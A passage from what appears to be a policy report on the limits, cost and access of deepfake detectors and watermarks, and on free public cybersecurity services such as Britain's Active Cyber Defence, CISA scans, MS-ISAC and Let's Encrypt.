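Even a detector much better than these would mostly raise false alarms on ordinary phone calls. Suppose 1 call in 1,000 uses a cloned voice, and a detector flags 95% of the fakes and 5% of the real calls. Out of 100,000 calls, 100 are fake, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 real calls. The share of alarms that are correct is

95 / (95 + 4,995) = 1.9%.

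The same detector is far more useful to someone who checks only suspicious material, as the table shows.

| Fakes among the items checked | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% |
| 1 in 10 | 68% |
| 1 in 2 | 95% |

A household that receives 1,000 calls a year would get about 50 false alarms, or one a week, and one correct alarm. After a few months, most people would ignore the warnings or turn them off. The software could reduce false alarms by warning only when the caller also asks for money. If 2% of honest callers do that and every criminal does, about half the warnings would be correct. But a family can also agree to hang up and call back on a known number whenever someone asks for money. This costs nothing and works however good the fake is, provided that a frightened parent remembers to do it.

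A bank can make much better use of the detector. Suppose its staff spend two minutes checking each of the 5,090 alarms, perhaps by sending a confirmation request to the customer's app. At $30 an hour, this costs $5,090, or $54 for each fake they catch. If each fake call would have cost $5,000, the checks prevent $475,000 of losses. Even if the detector correctly identified only 82% of fake calls and 82% of real ones, the checks would cost about $220 per fake caught, far less than the $5,000 loss prevented.

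The bank's accounts don't include the trouble that false alarms cause honest customers. If the detector misjudges a voice because of an illness or a bad line, it will probably do so whenever that person calls, so the same few customers may have to prove who they are every time.

### Marks attached when a file is made

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains the standard for C2PA credentials. When a camera or an AI tool saves a file, it can add a record of what made the file and when. It also computes a short code from the file's contents and signs the record and code with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature using a public key. If someone has changed the contents without making a new record, the code no longer matches them.

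However, anyone can delete the record, and a screenshot doesn't copy it. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* points out that the standard makes tampering evident but doesn't prevent the record from being removed. A valid signature also doesn't prove that a scene was real, since someone could use a signing camera to photograph a fake on a screen.

Google's SynthID puts a watermark in the image itself. One neural network adds a pattern that people can't see to a finished image, and another estimates whether a given image contains it. In *SynthID-Image*, Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) tested the version that Google supplies to partners on 10,000 photographs with 30 common kinds of edit, such as cropping and compression. When set to raise false alarms on about 0.1% of unmarked images, it found 99.98% of the watermarks, compared with 91% for the best competing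 method. It still found 98% when several edits were combined at their harshest settings.

These results are far better than those of the forensic detectors, but SynthID has an easier task because it looks for a pattern that Google designed to be found. It can also fail after simple changes to an image. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2026) found that it missed a Google-made image that had been photographed on a screen. The EBU also cites a Reuters test in July in which Meta's detector, which uses a different watermark, missed some of Meta's own images after they were cropped.

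InfoQ (2026) reports that OpenAI uses C2PA and SynthID together because the C2PA record holds more detail and the SynthID watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot. By 2026 Google, OpenAI, Meta and TikTok all had free public tools for checking for their own marks. Google's detector also recognises marks from partners including OpenAI and Nvidia, according to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*.

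Finding no mark is much weaker evidence than finding one. Suppose a newsroom thinks a clip is equally likely to be real or fake, and that 60% of such fakes carry a mark its tools would find. If the tools find nothing, the chance that the clip is fake drops from 50% to 29%. But if forgers avoid tools that add marks, and only 10% of their fakes carry one, it drops only to 47%. Forgers can run freely downloadable models on their own computers and leave the marks out, much as thieves in Mexico could choose car models without LoJack.

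Governments have started to require marks on AI-generated content and free ways to check them. The EU's AI Act has required companies to mark the output of new AI systems since 2 August 2026 and of older ones since 2 December (Freshfields, *EU AI Act Unpacked #33*, 2026). Companies can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code (European Commission, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*).

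The code, *CoP Transparency of AI generated content* (2026), requires signatories to provide a free tool for checking their marks. A company with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who make very large numbers of requests if the tool is expensive to run. But newsrooms, fact-checkers, researchers, charities and the police always get unlimited free use. Signatories also have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark checks work together, so that someone with a suspicious video doesn't have to try each company's website.

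The *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) has required companies to provide free public detection tools since August 2026, and sets a penalty of $5,000 per violation for each day a company fails to comply. It originally covered AI systems with more than a million monthly users. An amendment on 30 September removed that threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026).

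### Who gets screening, and at what price

Banks and call centres buy voice screening from firms such as Pindrop, and employers can buy screening for video meetings from start-ups such as Reality Defender and GetReal. In 2024, the engineering firm Arup lost about $25 million after an employee in Hong Kong joined a video meeting with deepfakes of colleagues. Sellers usually negotiate large contracts privately, which makes it hard for a small firm to compare prices. In 2025, Reality Defender offered 50 free scans a month, enough to check an occasional clip but not to screen a call centre's calls.

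Nvidia's Synthetic Video Detector is for broadcasters, news agencies and content moderators. It looks for traces of AI generation rather than added marks such as watermarks. The public can only try a demonstration, which gave the European Broadcasting Union mixed results.

Celebrities can pay firms such as Loti and Vermillio to search the internet for unauthorised copies of their faces and voices and to ask websites to remove them. The talent agency WME has worked with both. A fake advertisement may cost an actor income as well as embarrass them, so monitoring can pay for itself. A teacher whose face appears in a fake video might suffer more but would have no such income to offset the fee.

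YouTube has extended a similar service to almost all adults, starting with well-known people. It began developing its likeness detection tool in 2024 with the talent agency Creative Artists Agency and tested it with top creators including MrBeast, according to Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (2026). MediaPost's *YouTube Rolls Out Likeness Detection To All Creators Over 18* reports that about 4 million creators who could earn money on YouTube got access next, followed by a pilot group of civic leaders and journalists, then celebrities and their agencies. In May 2026 YouTube announced that it would open the tool to all eligible users over 18, according to Android Authority's *YouTube will now help you catch AI clones of yourself* (2026).

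YouTube's likeness detection tool searches the site for faces that resemble a user's, and the user decides whether to request removal. This avoids many false alarms, because people usually know whether they made a video. According to YouTube, users must own or manage a channel, and the tool isn't available in some countries. In the March pilot, they also had to provide a government ID and a video selfie. The tool doesn't recognise voices, and YouTube may leave a fake online if it is parody or satire, according to Digital Watch's *YouTube expands AI likeness detection tool to more creators*. The tool also doesn't cover fakes on other websites or in private messages.

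| Service | Who can use it | Price to the user | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial call screening | Mainly businesses | Usually negotiated | Staff must follow up alarms |
| SynthID Detector | Anyone | Free | Fakes without a SynthID mark |
| YouTube likeness detection | Most adults with a channel | Free | Voices and other websites |
| StopNCII | Adults shown in an intimate image | Free | Platforms that don't take part |
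| Take It Down Act request | People shown in an intimate image | Free | Other kinds of fake |

StopNCII, run by the British charity SWGfL, helps adults stop others from sharing intimate images of them, including AI-made ones. The victim selects the image on their phone or computer, which calculates a code from it called a hash. StopNCII receives only the hash and passes it to participating platforms, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and Reddit. The platforms compare it with the hashes of uploaded images and can block a match. An American charity runs a similar service for images of people under 18.

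With StopNCII, the victim identifies the image and platforms only have to recognise copies of it, which computers do well with little processing power. Nobody has to work out whether the image is fake, so the low accuracy of deepfake detectors doesn't matter. But victims need a copy of the image, and they may not learn that it exists until many other people have seen it.

In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 gives victims a legal right to have nonconsensual intimate images removed, whether real or AI-made. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. They must also make reasonable efforts to find identical copies, although Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) says it is unclear what efforts are reasonable. The Federal Trade Commission runs a complaints website and can seek penalties of $53,088 per violation, according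 to its *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026).

The day after the deadline, the FTC sent warning letters to a dozen companies that appeared not to comply. Federal prosecutors also announced the arrests of two people for violating the Act. These early steps don't show how quickly platforms now remove images.

The penalties also give platforms a reason to remove images without checking requests carefully. The Act protects platforms that remove lawful material in good faith, so a false complaint could take down a legitimate photograph at little risk to the platform. The Act's removal duty does not help someone whose cloned voice is used in a scam, or the Governor of the Bank of Italy, whom fraudsters imitated in fake investment videos in 2026.

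### The free detector that closed

TrueMedia.org tried to provide forensic detection to everyone. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, founded it to identify political deepfakes during the 2024 elections. One donor, the Uber co-founder Garrett Camp, paid for its whole first year, according to Kim's *From Deepfake Detection to AI Video Generation*. TrueMedia.org combined its own models with partners' tools and at first served only media organisations. It opened to the public for free on 18 September 2024 (*TrueMedia.org Makes Deepfake Detection Tool Freely Available to Public* (2024)).

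Less than four months later, on 7 January 2025, TrueMedia.org announced that it would close the service. It had analysed more than 60,000 items in under a year, according to *We're shutting down our deepfake detector and open-sourcing our technology* (2025). Etzioni told GeekWire that high running costs were one reason for the closure. The group had considered raising more money or becoming a for-profit company, but decided this did not fit its charter (GeekWire's *TrueMedia.org plans to shutter and open source its AI deepfake detector*).

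On 27 January it released its detection models and the code for its website and social media bot, under a licence that lets anyone use them, even commercially (*Open source release* (2025)). This made the software a public good, but most people had used the service, not the software. A local newspaper that wanted to replace the service would need someone to install the models, computers to run them, and new training data whenever better generators appeared. Keeping detection free therefore costs more than keeping a software patch free.

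The free service left behind real examples from many countries, submitted by its users, that helped make up the *Deepfake-Eval-2024* collection. Researchers have since used the collection to test commercial detectors whose sellers had little reason to publish poor results.

GeekWire reported that Georgetown University took over the project later in 2025. TrueMedia now invites people to request access to a test version. Its history suggests that a single donation can pay for building a free detector but may not be enough to keep it running.

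### Whether everyone should have access

Money isn't the only reason to restrict detectors. A forger who can use one can submit a fake, change it slightly and try again until it passes. Suppose a detector catches 95% of fakes, and each new version has an independent 5% chance of getting through. The chance that at least one of n versions passes is

1 − 0.95ⁿ,

which is 23% after five attempts, 64% after 20 and over 99% after 100. A skilled forger would do better than this, because each score shows whether the last change helped. With a copy of the detector's model, the forger could calculate which changes would lower the score most. AI companies ration their cyber models for a similar reason, since attackers could use them too.

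How much a forger gains from access to a detection tool depends on the method. The tool that checks C2PA signatures can safely be public, because forging a signature requires the secret key. Public access to a watermark detector is riskier, because forgers can use it to test whether they have removed a watermark. They could also try to add one to a genuine photograph, so that a politician caught taking a bribe could claim the evidence was AI-made. Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible and aim to make such attacks difficult and expensive. Open access could weaken forensic detectors most, because they rely on neither a secret key nor a mark designed to survive editing.

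In May 2025 Google opened a waiting list for its SynthID Detector to journalists, media professionals and researchers (Google's *SynthID Detector*). Google DeepMind's *SynthID Detector onboarding form* required applicants to be working journalists or verification professionals and to have a corporate email address. Freelancers could apply, but many would not have had such an address. Google has since opened the detector to everyone, so it presumably thought the risk of misuse was manageable. In May 2026 organisations still had to register for early access to the version that lets their software send requests automatically, which would also be the most useful version for a forger.

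Keeping a detector private offers less security than it seems to, because a criminal can subscribe under a false name, or upload a fake to a platform and see whether it stays online. It also prevents outsiders from checking how well the detector works, which is a serious drawback. *VendorBench-100* (2026) says that tests on real material have found detectors markedly less accurate than their sellers' marketing suggests. A bank that relied on the marketing might employ too few people to follow up the alarms. Someone wrongly accused of faking evidence because of a detector's result would have even more reason to want to know its error rates.

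A provider can reduce the risk without excluding the public by limiting how many files each person submits and by answering "probably fake" or "uncertain" instead of giving an exact score. In the example, a limit of five attempts keeps the forger's chance of success at 23%, unless the forger opens more accounts. Most people want to check only a few files, so the limit would rarely affect them. The EU code encourages such limits, and California's original Act allowed reasonable restrictions in response to demonstrable security risks.

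Providers can also give fuller access to newsrooms, courts and researchers. The EU code lets companies restrict forensic results to verified experts, mainly because of concern that the technology is too immature, rather than concern that forgers might use it. An untrained person might treat a score of 70% as proof, while a journalist can look for the original recording or call a witness. But restricting access leaves out people who need an answer quickly and don't know a journalist.

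Platforms can protect those people by screening files themselves. From January 2027, California will require large platforms to check for standard provenance data, show users what they find and avoid knowingly removing it. Platforms could also run forensic detectors, but a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag 50,000 of every million genuine uploads. Platforms would need people to review the flagged files, or would have to use the detector's score only to decide which files to examine further.

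Outsiders can test a detector without the seller publishing it. A public laboratory could run the detector on real and fake files that the seller has never seen, then publish the error rates. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology already tests companies' face-recognition software in much the same way. A court could also let each side's expert test a detector under a confidentiality order, including on recordings from the same phone or camera as the disputed evidence.

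## Free public cyber services and security features sold as extras

Governments provide some free protection against hacking and fraud, and a few of these services cover people who have never heard of them. Software companies have sometimes reserved useful security features for customers on more expensive plans. Making a tool free removes only one obstacle, because many tools also need someone with the time and skill to use them.

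### Britain's Active Cyber Defence

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, runs a group of free services called Active Cyber Defence. They deal with common, high-volume attacks and, according to the NCSC's *Active Cyber Defence The 6th Year*, do so while "removing the burden of action from the user".

One group of services blocks malicious addresses. When someone taps a link, their device looks up the website's numerical address in a directory called the domain name system (DNS). Protective DNS, which covers public bodies and schools, withholds the address if the site is on a list of malicious ones. It also stops malware already inside a network from contacting its operators, according to the NCSC's *Active Cyber Defence*. Since May 2024, a service called Share and Defend has passed similar lists to internet providers such as BT, which block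 the sites for their customers. Households don't have to install or pay for anything.

The Takedown Service looks for fake websites and asks their hosting companies to remove them, which protects everyone who would have visited. Organisations have to register for Early Warning, however, and tell the NCSC which internet addresses they use. The NCSC then alerts them when those addresses show signs of an infection or an exposed flaw.

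HSToday gives figures from the NCSC's 2025 review. The Takedown Service removed 1.2 million phishing campaigns, half of them within an hour. Protective DNS covered more than 13,000 schools, about 40% of those in the UK. Early Warning had 13,178 members and sent them 316,343 alerts, an average of 24 each. Britain has about 1.4 million businesses with employees, so Early Warning would reach less than 1% of them even if every member were such a business.

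These figures measure activity, and it is difficult to estimate from them how much harm the services prevented. Share and Defend has blocked a billion attempts to reach malicious sites, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's Cyber Service for Telcos Blocks One Billion Malicious Site Attempts*. If one in 100,000 of those attempts would have cost someone £1,000, the service prevented £10 million of losses, and if it was one in 10,000, £100 million. Many of the attempts probably came from software or from people who would have noticed the scam. A researcher at the defence institute RUSI pointed out that "highly significant" cyber incidents rose by 50% in the year the 2025 review covers. However, blocking common scams was never likely to stop the most serious attacks.

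The evidence on speed is better. In the first year of takedowns, the typical life of a website imitating the British government fell from 42 hours to 10. Britain's share of the world's phishing sites also fell, from over 5% in mid-2016 to about 3% in late 2017. The NCSC treated this as a success, and for people in Britain it probably was. But some of the fall in share may be due to criminals moving their fake websites to other countries, which they can do in minutes.

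The NCSC has begun to contact organisations that never registered with it. In 2026 the security firm Netcraft started delivering a service that scans British systems from outside and tells their operators about flaws, according to Netcraft's *A Decade of Proactive Protection* (2026). The service could reach many more small organisations than Early Warning does, but someone still has to read the warnings and fix the flaws.

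### Free scanning in the United States

The American agency CISA scans organisations' internet-facing systems every week and sends them a list of weaknesses. Governments at any level and private operators of critical infrastructure can sign up, so a city-owned water utility and a customer-owned electric cooperative would both qualify. The scan covers only what is visible from the internet, so it could find an unpatched website but not a weak password on an office computer.

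By August 2024, 7,791 critical infrastructure organisations had enrolled in CISA's free scans. That is less than a sixth of the number of community water systems alone, so most eligible organisations have not enrolled. CISA says participants typically reduce their exposure by 40% in the first year, but it has no comparison group, and organisations that sign up for scans probably already pay more attention to security.

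The effect of a warning about a particular flaw depends heavily on the recipient. In 2023 CISA sent 1,754 warnings about devices with flaws that ransomware groups were known to use. In 852 cases, or 49%, the operator patched the device, protected it in some other way or took it offline.

Some of those operators would have acted anyway. In *The Matter of Heartbleed* (2014), Durumeric and colleagues tested the effect of warnings about Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software. They warned a random half of the operators whose systems were still exposed, and the other half later. After eight days, 39.5% of the warned group had patched, compared with 26.8% of the others. Each 100 warnings therefore produced about 13 extra repairs, and about two thirds of the repairs in the warned group would have happened without a warning. If the same were true of CISA's warnings, they would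 have caused about 270 of the 852 repairs.

CISA's capacity has since shrunk. It lost around a third of its roughly 3,400 employees during 2025. In *Renewed CISA support comes too late for midterm prep*, DiMolfetta (2026) reports that election officials warned the cuts had weakened relationships and left smaller jurisdictions with fewer resources. CISA offered more help before the November elections, but some officials said it came too late to use.

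### MS-ISAC after federal funding

The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) shares warnings about cyberattacks among American state and local governments. If a county in Ohio finds a new kind of malware, the centre can tell a school district in Oregon what to look for. The Center for Internet Security, a non-profit, runs it with a round-the-clock operations team.

Membership of the centre used to be free, and more than 18,000 organisations belonged. The federal government contributed about $27 million a year, or roughly $1,500 per member. That funding ended on 30 September 2025, and the centre began charging fees that rise with a member's budget. By November 2026 it was still adapting, according to the National Association of Counties' *Cybersecurity group retools after funding cut* (2026).

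A fee based on budgets is easier for small towns to afford than a flat fee, but even small prices sharply reduced take-up among households in the Kenyan trials. Price may deter American towns less, since $1,000 is a tiny part of most towns' budgets. But someone still has to propose the purchase and a council has to approve it, and a town without security staff may have nobody to make the case.

When members leave, those who stay lose something too. As in the earlier example of pooled detection, 50 local governments that each have a 3% chance of reporting an attacker's malware have a 78% chance of at least one report. If half have left, it is

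1 − 0.97²⁵ = 53%.

The 25 that left also miss the warning if it comes. The loss to the remaining members is probably smaller than this suggests, because the governments most likely to leave are small ones that would rarely have detected the malware. The loss to those small governments is probably at least as large as this suggests, because they benefited most from what others detected.

Federal grants could have helped towns pay the fee, but the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which handles the money, at first banned spending them on MS-ISAC services. It relaxed the ban in July 2026. According to SC Media's *FEMA clarifies rules for cybersecurity grant funding* (2026), governments can now use grants to buy individual services through a membership organisation, but not to pay a membership fee that covers several services at once, because FEMA can't judge whether the price is reasonable.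 The rule is sensible for buying laptops but suits shared warnings badly, because the fee mostly pays for the operations team and passing a warning to one more town costs almost nothing.

The Center for Internet Security says in *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services* that governments can use grants for membership as well as services. This seems to conflict with FEMA's July rule, so a town would be wise to check before relying on it.

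Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill in June 2026 to restore the centre's federal funding (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Warner unveils bill to restore cyber information-sharing program funding*). The grant programme also needs renewing. State technology chiefs made restoring it their main request to Congress in September (Quinlan, 2026, *Restoring State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program tops NASCIO’s congressional priorities*), and officials from Florida, New York and Tennessee were still asking for this in November (StateTech, 2026, *States to Congress*).

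The Center for Internet Security has started a pilot with OpenAI in which state and local governments will use the company's technology to find security flaws and decide which to fix first. SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026) notes that many local governments have fewer than five dedicated security employees. Deciding what to fix may help them more than finding flaws, since a team that can't get through its existing list gains little from a longer one.

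### The logs that revealed a break-in at Microsoft

In 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge logins and read email at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce Departments. The State Department noticed in June because its staff had written their own alert for unusual entries in a detailed log of when messages were opened. Microsoft included this log only in its premium plans, so customers on cheaper plans could have had the same intruder without any record of which messages it opened.

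In 2023 Microsoft's main premium business plan cost $57 per user a month, and the plan below it cost $36. For an organisation with 100 employees, upgrading would have cost an extra $25,200 a year, although the premium plan included many other features.

Microsoft had some reason to charge, because storing detailed logs costs money and most customers never look at them. But the customers were not at fault, since the stolen key was Microsoft's, and a government review board blamed the intrusion partly on the company's "inadequate" security culture (Murphy and Stone, 2025, *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*). A supplier that charges customers for evidence of its own failures has less reason to prevent them, because fewer customers will find out.

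The log also helped people who hadn't paid for it. Once the State Department reported the intrusion, Microsoft could block the forged logins everywhere. If each of 22 victims has a 10% chance of having such a log and reading it, the chance that at least one reports the intrusion is 90%. With only three victims, it is 27%. Customers without the log are therefore much less likely to benefit from other people's vigilance in a small campaign.

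Under pressure from the US government, Microsoft announced in July 2023 that it would add the log to its standard plans and keep records for 180 days by default instead of 90. Federal agencies got the change by February 2024, and other customers got it later. A small charity now has the same kind of email log that the State Department had, but probably has no one to write alerts based on it.

### Paid security updates for Windows 10

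Microsoft stopped issuing free security updates for Windows 10 on 14 October 2025, when about 40% of Windows computers still ran it. Many of these computers were too old to run Windows 11. Their owners could buy a new computer, pay for extended updates or keep using the old one without updates.

| Customer | Terms for extended updates |
|---|---|
| Household outside the European Economic Area | $30 for the first year, or free to users who backed up their settings to a Microsoft account or spent reward points |
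| Household in the European Economic Area | Free for the first year, without the backup condition |
| Business | $61 per computer in the first year, then $122, then $244 |
| School | $1 per computer in the first year, then $2, then $4 |

European households got better terms after consumer groups objected that Microsoft was tying security updates to its other services. Britain is outside the European Economic Area, so British households got the same terms as American ones. They still had a free option, but only if they knew about it and accepted the backup.

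A water utility with 20 old computers would pay Microsoft $1,220 for security updates in the first year and $8,540 over three years. New computers at $700 each would cost $14,000 and last longer. The rising price of updates gives customers a good reason to replace old machines, which improves security because newer versions of Windows have better built-in defences. Free updates for ever would weaken that reason and require Microsoft to keep paying engineers to repair an operating system it no longer sells.

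Once Microsoft has written an update for paying customers, though, giving it to everyone else costs very little, and attackers can learn from the update even if other customers don't receive it. Microsoft has made exceptions in emergencies. It released its Windows XP patch to everyone during the WannaCry outbreak, but the worm had already infected many computers. Microsoft also already varies its prices widely, so it could offer small utilities the school price. The utility with 20 computers would then pay $140 over three years.

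### How Let's Encrypt made website certificates free

When a browser connects to a website over HTTPS, it encrypts the traffic so that others on the network can't read or change it. The website needs a certificate, a signed file showing that an encryption key belongs to it. Site owners used to buy certificates, often for tens of dollars a year, and install them by hand.

Let's Encrypt, a non-profit service backed by Mozilla and others, opened to the public in December 2015. When software on a web server requests a certificate, Let's Encrypt sends it a random code. The software puts the code at a specific address on the website, and Let's Encrypt checks that it is there to confirm that the requester controls the site. The software then installs the certificate and renews it automatically every couple of months.

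The share of pages that Firefox users loaded over HTTPS rose from about 40% at the end of 2015 to about 80% by 2020. Let's Encrypt was only one cause of the increase. Google had started to favour encrypted sites in its search results in 2014, and from July 2018 its Chrome browser labelled unencrypted sites "Not secure". But the warnings would have been much harder to justify if every small club and parish council had had to buy a certificate to remove them.

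Automation seems to have mattered at least as much as price. The company StartCom had given away basic certificates for years before Let's Encrypt, but site owners had to apply for them and install them manually. With Let's Encrypt, hosting companies could encrypt millions of customers' websites at once, and many of those customers never made a decision about it.

In 2019 Let's Encrypt served about 150 million websites on a budget of around $3.6 million, or roughly two cents per site, funded by donations and sponsors. Criminals can get free certificates too, and most phishing sites now use HTTPS, so a padlock in the browser shows that the connection is private but not that the website is legitimate.

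### Why free tools go unused

Free services differ in how much work they leave to the people they protect.

| Service | What the protected organisation has to do |
|---|---|
| Takedown of fake websites | Nothing |
| Blocking by an internet provider | Nothing, if its provider takes part |
| Website certificate | Nothing, if its hosting company handles it |
| CISA scan or Early Warning | Register, read the results and fix the flaws |
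| Detailed email logs | Know what to look for and keep looking |
| AI model that finds flaws | Run it, check its findings and make the repairs |

The water utility gets the full benefit of the first three rows even if its technician is out reading meters, but much less from the last three. Many of the AI companies' offers, such as OpenAI's Daybreak credits, belong in the bottom row.

Murphy and Stone call organisations like this utility "trailing-edge" because they run old software, employ few security staff and install patches slowly. Not all of them are tiny. In a UK government survey that the paper cites, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year, though none of these measures requires expensive software.

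Equifax, a large American credit agency, is an example. In March 2017 the maintainers of Apache Struts, a free program that Equifax used, published a patch for a serious flaw. The US government alerted Equifax, which patched its systems within days but missed one old application. Hackers got in through that application in May and stole records on about 148 million Americans. Equifax took 76 days to notice, partly because nobody had renewed an expired certificate that its monitoring equipment needed to inspect the traffic. The company had money and a security team, but it hadn't acted in time on an earlier audit that recommended automatic patching and a proper list of its software.

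Murphy and Stone point out that neglecting security can be rational. Suppose a criminal group would have to spend $20,000 of skilled people's time to attack a water utility, with a 5% chance of a $200,000 ransom. The expected ransom is only $10,000, so the group leaves the utility alone, and the utility sees no reason to spend more on security. If AI cuts the cost of the attack to $1,000, the utility becomes worth attacking even though it has changed nothing. Murphy and Stone expect many such organisations to increase their spending only after they are attacked.

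This argument is convincing about the direction of change but not its speed. In September 2026, more than a year after the paper appeared and shortly before Black October, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

AI could do some of the missing work if organisations could trust it to act alone. In the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, Dave Chismon, one of the agency's chief technology officers, explains why defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers. An attacker's program can easily check whether an attack has worked and try again if it hasn't. A defender's program works on live systems, often without a clear sign of success, and a bad patch or firewall rule can shut down the business it was meant to protect. A person therefore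 has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it. Even with free AI tools, the water utility's technician would still have to review at least any change that could stop the pumps.

Chismon suggests starting with tasks where mistakes do little harm, such as summarising reports about threats. He also proposes judging each automated action by how far it reaches, how serious and predictable its effects are, how critical the system is and whether someone can undo the action. By these criteria, blocking one suspicious email is safer to automate than restarting a water-treatment controller.

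In an interview with BCS, the British computing society, GCHQ warned of a divide between organisations that can use AI for defence and those that can't. Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, partly blames earlier decisions. "For decades we have collectively got away with tech on the cheap," he said, as quoted by Constantin (2026) in *NCSC annual review*. A free scan can't fix a twenty-year-old control system that an organisation kept to save money, because the manufacturer may no longer issue patches for it.

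### Hands-on help

If small organisations lack people more than tools, the obvious response is to lend them people. Giving each of the 50,000 water systems in the United States 40 hours of a contractor's time a year, at $50 an hour, would cost $2,000 per system, or $100 million in total. That is nearly four times what the federal government used to spend on MS-ISAC, but a tenth of OpenAI's commitment.

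There is little evidence that such help reduces break-ins. The most striking figure is that businesses that implement Cyber Essentials are 92% less likely to claim on their cyber insurance (NCSC, 2024). Cyber Essentials is a British government-backed certificate for organisations that have five basic protections, including prompt updates and access controls. But careful businesses are more likely to seek a certificate, and they would probably have made fewer claims without it. The figure also concerns the protections, not the help that some small firms get in setting them up.

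A proper test of free help would be fairly simple. More utilities will apply than a programme can serve in its first year, so it could choose by lottery, scan all the applicants from outside and compare those it helped with those it didn't a year later. The Heartbleed researchers tested their warnings in much the same way. Outside scans would miss weak passwords and untested backups, so the programme would also need to inspect some utilities in person.

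About a fifth of American states are adopting arrangements in which the state provides monitoring and emergency help to towns, schools and hospitals, according to Deloitte, which surveys state security chiefs and also sells consulting to governments. If 30 towns share an analyst who costs $150,000 a year, the cost per town is $5,000, far less than hiring its own. The help is needed. The share of state security chiefs who were "not very confident" in the security of local governments and universities rose from 35% in 2022 to 63% in 2026.

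### Objections to free public provision

One objection is that governments move too slowly. Congress created the state and local grant programme in November 2021 with $1 billion to spend over four years. Auditors found that about $172 million had reached 33 states and territories by August 2024. OpenAI, by comparison, wants its $1 billion used within six months. Speed is also a concern with Cyber Shield, a British plan to use AI agents to find and repair weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure. Computer Weekly reported that GCHQ's director described the blueprint in May 2026, but Chismon wrote in September that the problem of making autonomous defence safe enough was still unsolved.

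The objection applies more to grants than to services. A town that wants a grant has to wait for a state plan, an application and a purchase, whereas an internet provider can block a website for all its customers soon after the NCSC lists it. But a small shop's website listed by mistake would be blocked just as quickly for customers of every participating provider, so the NCSC and the providers need a quick way to correct errors.

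Another objection is that free public services depend on yearly budgets. MS-ISAC and CISA are strong evidence for this, and state technology chiefs named unreliable funding as a major concern in a survey described in StateScoop's *States confront growing cyber gaps as critical infrastructure threats rise, report finds* (2026). A town that let its own monitoring lapse because it had free federal help would have been worse off in October 2025 than one that had never relied on that help. Private donations aren't necessarily steadier, though. TrueMedia.org's free deepfake detector lasted less than four months after opening to the public. Let's Encrypt has survived on donations for more than ten years, helped by very low costs per user and sponsors whose businesses benefit from encryption.

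Critics also worry that free services displace private suppliers, who might otherwise develop something better, but there is little sign of this so far. Governments often pay private firms to deliver the services, as the NCSC pays Netcraft, and companies still sell certificates to large customers who want support and guarantees. Some suppliers of basic certificates surely lost sales to Let's Encrypt, but that is a weak argument against making certificates free, because buyers saved money and far more websites gained encryption.

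The NCSC still takes the worry seriously. Since 2024 its policy has been to provide only what the market can't and to hand over most successful new services within three years. In March 2026 it closed two older free tools, Web Check and Mail Check, which looked for security problems in public bodies' websites and email, and advised users to find commercial replacements. A large city council can easily buy a replacement, but a parish council that used the free tools may stop checking, even though a commercial supplier would have earned very little from that council.

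## Who should provide protection, and who should pay for it

When Britain's NCSC closed its free website checker and told users to find a commercial one, private companies would now run the checks and each public body would have to pay for its own. The NCSC could have moved the checks to private companies and still paid for them itself, by buying a commercial checker for every council in the country.

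Arguments about public and private protection often mix up who produces a service, who pays for it and who is entitled to it. Netcraft, a private company, runs taxpayer-funded scans that organisations receive without asking. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit funded by donors, issues certificates to anyone with a website. A British bank may buy fraud software from a private firm and spread the cost over all its customers, while the law entitles many fraud victims to a refund. Someone can therefore want everyone to have protection and also want private companies to compete to supply it.

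### Security as a right and as a shared good

The philosopher Henry Shue argued in *Basic Rights* (1980) that physical security is a basic right, meaning one that people need before they can enjoy any other. A country may give everyone the vote, for instance, but a person who expects a beating at the polling station can't really use it. Shue thought subsistence, including clean water and enough food, is a basic right for the same reason.

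Shue argued that a right entitles people to social arrangements that protect them against "standard threats", the common and serious dangers that a society can do something about. He held that others have a duty to avoid harming them, to protect them from anyone who would, and to help them if that protection fails. Because protection requires police, courts and taxes, Shue rejected the view that security, unlike food, requires only self-restraint from other people.

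Shue's argument, which was not about computers, fits some attacks much better than others. An attacker who stops a utility from treating its water threatens people's health. A scammer who takes a pensioner's rent money may threaten subsistence, and such scams could become a standard threat as AI makes them cheaper to run. A fake advertisement that costs an actor some income hardly affects either right. The argument supports a guaranteed minimum of protection for everyone, especially people who could lose their water, medical care or the money they live on. It doesn't determine whether a government or a company should produce it.

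In *Civilizing Security* (2007), the criminologist Ian Loader and the legal scholar Neil Walker argue that security is a shared good in a deeper sense than economists mean, because people feel secure partly through belonging to a community whose members would protect them. A family that hires guards may be safer but still fear everyone outside the gate, and it has less reason to support protection for others. Loader and Walker therefore want the state to coordinate and supervise protection, even where private firms and volunteers provide some of it.

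They also take criticism of the state seriously, including the complaints that it interferes too much, favours powerful groups and lacks local knowledge. The lack of local knowledge is a particular problem in cyber defence. A national agency can scan a utility's website, but perhaps only the utility's technician knows which pump controller fails when restarted.

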